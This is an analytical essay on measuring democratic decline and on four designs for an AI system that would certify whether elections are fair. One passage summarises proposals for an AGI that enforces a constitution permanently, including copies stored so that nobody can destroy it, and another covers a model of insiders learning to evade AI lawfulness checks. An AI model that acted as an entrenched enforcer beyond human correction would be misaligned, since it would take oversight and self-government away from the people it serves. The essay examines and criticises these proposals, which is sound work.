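Bright Line Watch regularly asks American political scientists to rate their country's democracy from 0 to 100. The average rating fell from 67 after the November 2024 election to 55 in February 2025. Events may fully justify the drop, but the survey cannot separate a real decline from a bias the experts share. Little and Meng's concern about such bias is especially relevant when experts rate their own government during intense news coverage. In *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* (2024), Yana Gorokhovskaia, Freedom House's research director for strategy and design, disputes that shared bias explains her organisation's ratings and responds to the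 suggestion that coders based in the United States are behind the global decline.

Polity, another widely used dataset, lowered its score for the United States from 10 to 8 after Trump's election in 2016, then to 7 in 2019 and 5 in 2020. Somalia and Haiti also had a 5, and by convention a country with that score is not a democracy. Little and Meng object that even the 8 was lower than the score Polity gave the United States in the Jim Crow era, when southern states kept most Black citizens from voting.

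In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. They take control in January 2027. Like Fidesz's defeat, the result shows that the contest was real but not that it was fair, and Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt had said that the opposition could win. The result makes it harder to argue that the government had seriously harmed the Democrats' ability to compete for Congress. However, the presidency was not at stake, and the result cannot show how many donors, broadcasters or candidates had already decided that opposing the government was too risky.

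The two kinds of measurement now give opposite results. One of Little and Meng's measures includes midterm elections, so the result would be recorded as a defeat for the ruling party, which is a good sign for democracy. The expert survey had recorded a steep decline the year before. A language model trained mostly on older ratings would probably classify the United States as a democracy, while a newer one might repeat whichever side of the argument was more common in its training data. Averaging the two answers would not resolve the scholars' disagreement about how much harm to the opposition is too much.

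## The cases compared, and four ways to design an AI enforcer

The five countries supply eight scored elections. An asterisk marks a disputed pass.

| Item | Peru 2000 | Mexico 1994 | Mexico 2000 | Hungary 2022 | Hungary 2026 | Turkey 2023 | Venezuela 2012 | Venezuela 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. On schedule | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
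| 2. Adult suffrage | Pass | Pass* | Pass | Pass* | Pass* | Pass* | Pass | Doubtful |
| 3. Secret ballot | Pass | Pass* | Pass | Pass | Pass* | Pass | Pass | Pass* |
| 4. More than one party | Pass* | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 5. Candidates admitted | **Fail** | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass* | Pass* | **Fail** |
| 6. Lawful commission | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass* |
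| 7. Observers | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass* | Pass* |
| 8. Polling-station results | **Fail** | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass* | Pass | **Fail** |
| 9. Appeal to a court | Doubtful | Doubtful | Pass | Pass | Pass | Doubtful | Pass | Doubtful |
| 10. Winner takes office | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass* | Pass* | **Fail** |
| State and party | **Fail** | **Fail** | Doubtful | **Fail** | **Fail** | **Fail** | **Fail** | **Fail** |
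| Equal treatment | **Fail** | Doubtful | Pass | Doubtful | **Fail** | **Fail** | Doubtful | **Fail** |
| Media access | **Fail** | **Fail** | Pass* | **Fail** | **Fail** | **Fail** | **Fail** | **Fail** |

The five formal failures were all on items 5, 8 and 10, and all came from Peru in 2000 and Venezuela in 2024. An enforcer that refused certification for any formal failure would have certified the other six elections. Five of those six failed at least two fairness items. The sixth, Mexico in 2000, is the only one of the eight elections that came close to passing every item.

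A stricter enforcer that counted every doubt as a failure would also refuse to certify Mexico's 1994 election and Turkey's 2023 election, but for a poor reason. Both doubts are about who has the final say in election disputes, which had little to do with the PRI's money or Turkey's prosecutions. The stricter enforcer would still certify both Hungarian elections and Venezuela's 2012 election.

Some abuses, such as biased television and government advertising, pass because no item covers them. Others pass because they satisfy the wording of an item, as with a politically motivated conviction that bars a candidate or a partisan but lawfully appointed election commission. Adding items would catch only the abuses that no item covers now.

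No case scored worse than a disputed pass on items 1, 4, 6 and 7, so these items don't help distinguish a competitive authoritarian regime from a democracy. They are still worth keeping, because a one-party state would fail item 4.

All seven unfair elections fail on separation of state and party and on media access, but three are only doubtful on equal treatment. Unequal treatment is harder to establish than the other two failures, which anyone can document by recording a news programme or photographing a public bus at a rally.

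The table provides almost no evidence about whether a design would wrongly condemn fair elections, because its countries were chosen for their unfair ones. A design also has to work for fair democracies where one party keeps winning. Sweden's Social Democrats governed from 1932 to 1976 with one short break, and Japan's Liberal Democrats governed from 1955 to 1993 without a break.

### Proposals for an AI that upholds a constitution

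*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) makes the most detailed case that AI could do this work. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would make it feasible to build institutions that faithfully pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. It doesn't claim that anybody will build them. One of its example goals is to keep future decisions democratic.

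Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* lists the steps for a dominant power that wants to make a constitution permanent:

1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. Give it the means to enforce the constitution, for example by designing all military and police AIs to obey the document and to consult the AGI when its meaning is in dispute.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that nobody can easily destroy it.
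4. Reload the original from time to time, to check that the AIs now doing the work still have the goals they started with.

The last step would be like letting the US Supreme Court question Madison and Hamilton. Two countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty.

For hard cases, Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting several fresh copies, briefing each one differently and having them discuss the answer. A majority vote among many copies would remove random changes in their values. Finnveden and colleagues are confident that the instructions can be stored without error, but less confident that an AI can be made to follow them, a problem nobody has yet solved.

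These methods stop the instructions from changing, but they can't correct instructions that were wrong from the start. If the founders had defined a democratic election by the ten formal items, every fresh copy would vote to certify Hungary's 2022 election.

Finnveden and colleagues recognise that locking in bad values could be a catastrophe. They think it might be better to build an institution that resists every source of change except a few approved ones, such as democratic voting. That is sensible, but it makes the test for elections even more important, because if voters can change the enforcer's rules, the enforcer has to decide which votes were democratic.

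### Four designs

The designs below could all run on today's language models, and none needs an AGI with an army.

| Design | Unfair elections it would certify | Fair elections it might condemn | Data needed | Who controls the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal checklist | Five of the seven in the table | Few, mainly where records are poor | Laws, registers, polling-station results | The government, though parties may hold copies of tally sheets |
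| Numerical thresholds | Those with hidden money, hostile coverage or selective prosecution | Those with a very popular party or a national emergency | Party accounts, advertising contracts, broadcasts | Parties and the government, though anyone can record broadcasts |
| Open fairness standard | Those where the evidence is hidden or the model is lenient | Those where the model is harsh or mistakes popularity for unfairness | All of the above, plus observers' reports and prosecution files | The government holds the prosecution files; observers and journalists hold much of the rest |
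| Outcome test | Those that incumbents lose, or win soon after taking power | Those with a popular party that has governed for decades | Past election results | The election commission |

### The formal checklist, with one more item

Adding a check for changes to term limits would be easy and would improve the formal checklist. Freedom House's *Overstaying Their Welcome* (2026) found that current heads of state in at least 36 countries had changed the rules on term limits to stay in power, or had benefited from such changes. Over 85% of presidents who try to prolong their time in office govern countries that Freedom House rates Not Free, and the rest govern countries it rates Partly Free.

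The new item could read: "No candidate benefits from a change to term limits made while that candidate's party governed." Turkey in 2023 would fail it, because Erdoğan's third candidacy depended on the constitutional changes of 2017. Venezuela in 2012 would also fail, because Chávez lost a referendum on abolishing term limits in 2007 but won another in 2009 (Corrales and Stokes 2026, *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit*). The checklist would then certify three unfair elections instead of five. Mexico in 1994 and the two elections in Hungary would still pass, because the PRI changed its president every six years and Hungary had no term limit for prime ministers.

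Chávez could reply that the voters had agreed. The item would still let voters relax a limit if the change helped only later leaders from other parties. A softer version could bar only the sitting leader from benefiting. False condemnations should be rare, since none of the presidents in Freedom House's count governs a country it rates Free. That evidence is partly circular, though, because evading a term limit may have lowered a country's rating.

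### A cap on airtime, and how to get round it

Numerical limits like those in Mexico's 1996 reform can catch some of what the formal items miss. The PRI would have exceeded a 50% cap on any party's share of campaign spending in 1994, but not in 2000. But the 2000 accounts left out the oil workers' money, and a cap chosen after looking at both elections will fit both.

Suppose instead that an enforcer caps the ruling party's share of campaign news at 60%. A state television channel carries 100 minutes of such news a day, and its managers want to obey the cap without helping the opposition:

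| Minutes a day | Before the cap | After the cap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favourable news about the ruling party | 80 | 55 |
| Neutral news about the opposition | 10 | 5 |
| Hostile news about the opposition | 10 | 40 |
| Government advertising | 0 | 30 |
| **Ruling party's share of news** | **80%** | **55%** |
| **Share of all minutes that help the ruling party** | **90%** | **96%** |

The enforcer would record a great improvement, although viewers now see half as much neutral news about the opposition as before.

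The enforcer could close one loophole by counting the advertising, which brings the ruling party to 85 of 130 minutes, or 65%. The channel would then cut the advertising to 12 minutes, which would lower the ruling party's share to just under 60%, though about 96% of the minutes would still help the party. To stop this, the enforcer would have to count hostile news too, and somebody would have to decide which news is hostile.

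The definition of the ruling party also matters. By ODIHR's 2026 figures, the Hungarian channels M1, TV2 and Hír TV would all have met the cap if only coverage of Fidesz itself counted, but would have broken it if coverage of the government counted too.

Democracies have trouble with airtime rules as well. French broadcasters must reserve a third of political speaking time for the president and the government, and divide the rest fairly among the parties. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that over six weeks in the autumn of 2021, the private news channel CNews used the hours between midnight and 5:59 a.m. to broadcast 82% of the government side's speeches and 53% of those by the left-wing party La France insoumise. According to Electron Libre's *RN sur France Inter*, the regulator found a similar pattern on public radio, where the far-right Rassemblement national got nearly 60%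 of its speaking time on France Inter and more than 70% on France Info during the same hours. The regulator could spot this easily because the broadcasts are public and timestamped, but a government's secret payments to a channel are much harder to find.

### Rulers who learn the test

In *Stealth Authoritarianism* (2015), the legal scholar Ozan Varol argues that this kind of adaptation explains much of modern authoritarianism. He assumes that rulers want to keep power and weigh the consequences of their actions. After the Cold War, Western governments and lenders tied aid and membership of international bodies to democratic criteria, so rulers had more to lose from open repression. They began suing journalists for libel instead of jailing them without trial, and prosecuting opponents for tax offences instead of banning them.

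The criteria mostly covered obvious defects, so rulers who changed their methods could pass. The Community of Democracies, a club of more than 100 states with a list of democratic requirements, included Azerbaijan, Russia and Venezuela. Polity, the dataset that later marked down the United States, gave Orbán's Hungary 10 out of 10 and Turkey 9. Varol adds that passing hid the abuse and also gave these governments political cover through the label "democracy".

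A ruler can also obey a judgment in a way that defeats its purpose. After the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Hungary's lower retirement age for judges, Orbán reinstated the judges but put them in less influential posts. EU law did not require him to return them to their old posts.

Varol's explanation is plausible but hard to test, because leaders may have other reasons to prefer legal methods. Orbán had the votes to change any law, so he had little need to break one. Varol also sees a benefit in the shift to legal methods, since libel suits and tax cases are less cruel than torture, and a regime that has to keep up democratic appearances may leave room for real democracy to grow. An enforcer that only pushed rulers from violence to subtler abuses would still do some good.

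Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, turns the idea of learning the test into a formal model. Peterson's subject is government offices that use AI to check whether decisions are lawful, and then come under a leader who wants to abuse them. Let *F₀* be the chance that open abuse succeeds, *x* how widely the government uses the system, and *s* how standardised its criteria are. The chance that some abuse succeeds is

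*F = 1 − (1 − F₀) × e^(−μ)*, where *μ = μ₀ + η × x × s*

Here *μ* measures how easily insiders find abuses that pass the check, *μ₀* is its level without standardised criteria, and *η* is how much standardisation helps them. Clearer criteria make open abuse easier to catch, so *F₀* falls, but they also make the boundary easier to learn. With invented numbers (*μ₀* = 0 and *η × x* = 0.3), the result might be:

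| Standardisation, *s* | Open abuse succeeds | Abuse that passes the check succeeds | Either succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 14% | 27% |
| 1 | 10% | 26% | 33% |

In Peterson's model, some standardisation helps a lot, but beyond some point more does harm. This reversal depends on the gains against open abuse diminishing and on clearer rules not shrinking the grey area too fast. Peterson has no data on real governments, so the model shows only that the reversal is possible.

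A government facing an outside enforcer would have fewer chances to experiment than an official with direct access to the checking system. The government could still run a copy of the same language model and test draft laws until one passed. Peterson suggests limiting how many versions anyone can submit and keeping the reviewers separate from the people who carry out the policy. Neither precaution helps much if the enforcer's model and instructions are public.

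### An open standard of fairness

Under an open standard, the AI would weigh the evidence and judge whether the contest was fair. In the airtime example, it could count the hostile coverage against the government even if no rule mentioned it.

The French regulator, Arcom, already works in this way. After a complaint by Reporters sans frontières, a press-freedom group, it examined CNews's output for March 2025. Arcom reviewed 168 hours of the channel's most-watched programmes, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Arcom's *Plurality of thought and opinion* explains that staff noted the topics, the views participants expressed and the room given to opposing views. They then asked whether there was a "manifest and persistent imbalance", and Arcom served the channel with a formal notice. A language model could review every channel in a country this way every day, using recordings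 that the government does not control.

Going by the scores in the table, an enforcer applying an open standard would reject all seven unfair elections and probably certify Mexico's in 2000. This isn't evidence that an AI would do as well, because people produced the fairness scores by applying an open standard themselves, often with hindsight about secrets such as the PRI's oil money. Selective prosecution may stay hidden longer. Varol notes that even American defendants very rarely win a claim of it.

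The AI could also misjudge the evidence it has. It might be too harsh or too lenient, as models were in the rating experiments, or read the media item too literally. And a model that had learned to look for ruling parties with unusual advantages might condemn a popular one. For decades the trade unions gave Sweden's Social Democrats money and members that no opponent could match. The AI would have to recognise that unions are not the state and that their members were free to vote for someone else.

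### Whether incumbents ever lose

An outcome test certifies a country if voters have removed the governing party recently enough. The enforcer needs only a list of past results and doesn't have to judge fairness.

A leader's defeat is weak evidence that the election was fair, as the cases collected by Corrales and Stokes show. They count 27 episodes since 1999, in 22 countries, in which an elected leader eroded democracy. Twenty of these leaders left office without establishing an authoritarian regime. Six of them lost an election, in Hungary, Poland, Brazil, the United States, Botswana and Zambia, and six more left because of term limits. Corrales told Gultasli, in *Prof. Corrales*, that such leaders' elections are often "incredibly rigged", but that a united opposition that brings out new voters can still win.

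The test also needs a time limit, and no limit works well. Suppose an election fails if more than 15 years have passed since voters last voted out a governing party. Peru in 2000, Hungary in 2022 and Venezuela in 2012 all pass, because their governments had been in power for 10 to 14 years. Hungary in 2026 passes because Fidesz lost. Mexico in 1994, Turkey in 2023 and Venezuela in 2024 fail, but so does Sweden in 1973.

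A limit of eight years would flag every unfair election in the table except Hungary's in 2026. But it would also flag Britain's in 1992, when the Conservatives had governed for 13 years, and Germany's in 2017, when Angela Merkel's party had led the government for 12. The leaders Corrales and Stokes studied spent nine years in office on average, so a limit long enough to exclude Britain and Germany will usually take effect too late.

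It is also unclear what counts as removal. The PRI replaced its president on time for 71 years, so it would have passed a test based on changes of leader rather than party throughout that period. In Venezuela in 2024, the official figures showed the incumbent winning, but the tally sheets showed that he lost. An enforcer that relied on the tally sheets and checked only whether the incumbent had lost would certify that election, even though he stayed in office.

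A long period without a defeat is still a good reason to look more closely. By 1994, Mexico's ruling party had gone 65 years without one, which would have justified an investigation but not a ruling.

### Power over who may govern

An open standard is the only one of the four designs that could catch most of these abuses, but it gives the AI, or whoever trains it, power over who may govern. Suppose a government loses its foreign loans just before the next election because the AI ruled against it. The country's voters cannot vote out the company that trained the model, and the company could affect the result without taking a bribe or favouring a party. If its staff have a slightly stricter idea than others of how much harm to an opposition is "serious", the model may learn that idea, and the government may fall because of it.

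People who write fixed rules also have power, but they choose a spending cap in public, usually before anyone knows which party it will hurt in a given year. Under an open standard, the decisive judgement comes after the campaign, when everyone knows who will gain from it.

Critics have already raised a version of this objection to what Anthropic calls a constitution for its model Claude. Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* argues that real constitutions deter abuses of power, partly by dividing that power. An extract in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) points out that Anthropic writes the document, interprets it, enforces it and "can rewrite it tomorrow". *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) adds that the document covers only the company's general-access models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. An election enforcer might well be a specialised model, so its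 rules could differ from the published ones.

**Published reasons.** If the enforcer publishes its evidence and reasoning, the losing side can look for mistakes and journalists can repeat the analysis. Written reasons may leave out what drove a decision, as the judges' reasons did in the war-crimes experiment. But outsiders can test an AI model by swapping the parties' names and running the case again to see whether the ruling changes, which nobody can do with a judge. The drawback, as in Peterson's model, is that the government also learns from each set of reasons what the enforcer will accept.

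**Human appeal.** A panel of judges could have the power to overturn the AI's ruling before it takes effect. The government must not choose the judges, or it would regain the influence the AI was meant to remove. They would also have to decide within weeks, whereas the Strasbourg court took four years to rule on Demirtaş's case. If the judges were as lenient about abuses before election day as human observers tend to be, they would correct false condemnations more reliably than false certifications.

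**Several independent models.** Suppose five models each have a 10% chance of wrongly certifying an unfair election. If their mistakes are independent, a majority will be wrong less than 1% of the time. If all five learned the same mistake from the same news and expert ratings, the majority could be wrong close to 10% of the time. Models from different companies share much of their training material, so the real error rate would lie somewhere in between.

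Open disagreement among the models could also help the government. *Competing Verdicts*, by Morrison, Savun and colleagues, studied conflicting statements by election observers in 115 countries that were not liberal democracies, from 1990 to 2012, and found that they reduced protest after elections. In a survey experiment in Turkey, people who saw conflicting verdicts viewed the election more favorably and were less willing to support protests. One joint finding that states how far the models disagreed would be safer than five separate verdicts.

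**Findings without automatic sanctions.** The enforcer could publish what it found and leave the consequences to voters, courts, lenders and other governments. This design answers the objection most directly, because a biased model could mislead people but could not remove anyone from office. It also makes gaming less rewarding.

Governments might ignore the findings. Election observers have no power to punish anyone either, yet Democratic Audit's *Electoral observation missions promote competitive elections in autocracies* (2018) reports that their presence raises the probability of an opposition victory in autocracies by about 14% on average. The analysis tries to account for rulers who invite observers only when they feel safe, but it may not do so fully. Observers can also deter fraud by being in polling stations, which an AI reading documents would not do.

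Findings could also affect rulers personally. Simpser and Donno, whose study linked good observation to a later decline in the rule of law, proposed a public rating of leaders' democratic records. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2012), they hoped a bad rating would damage a leader's career after leaving office. That might deter a president who wants a post at an international organisation, but it would be unlikely to deter one who expects to go to prison after losing power.

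Without automatic sanctions, the decision goes back to people with other interests, as the EU had when it judged Hungary's courts. A middle course would impose automatic sanctions only for failures that anyone can verify, such as missing polling-station results, and publish the findings on fairness without sanctions attached. But a government could then avoid every automatic sanction by cheating as Fidesz did, and nobody would have to act on the enforcer's most important findings.
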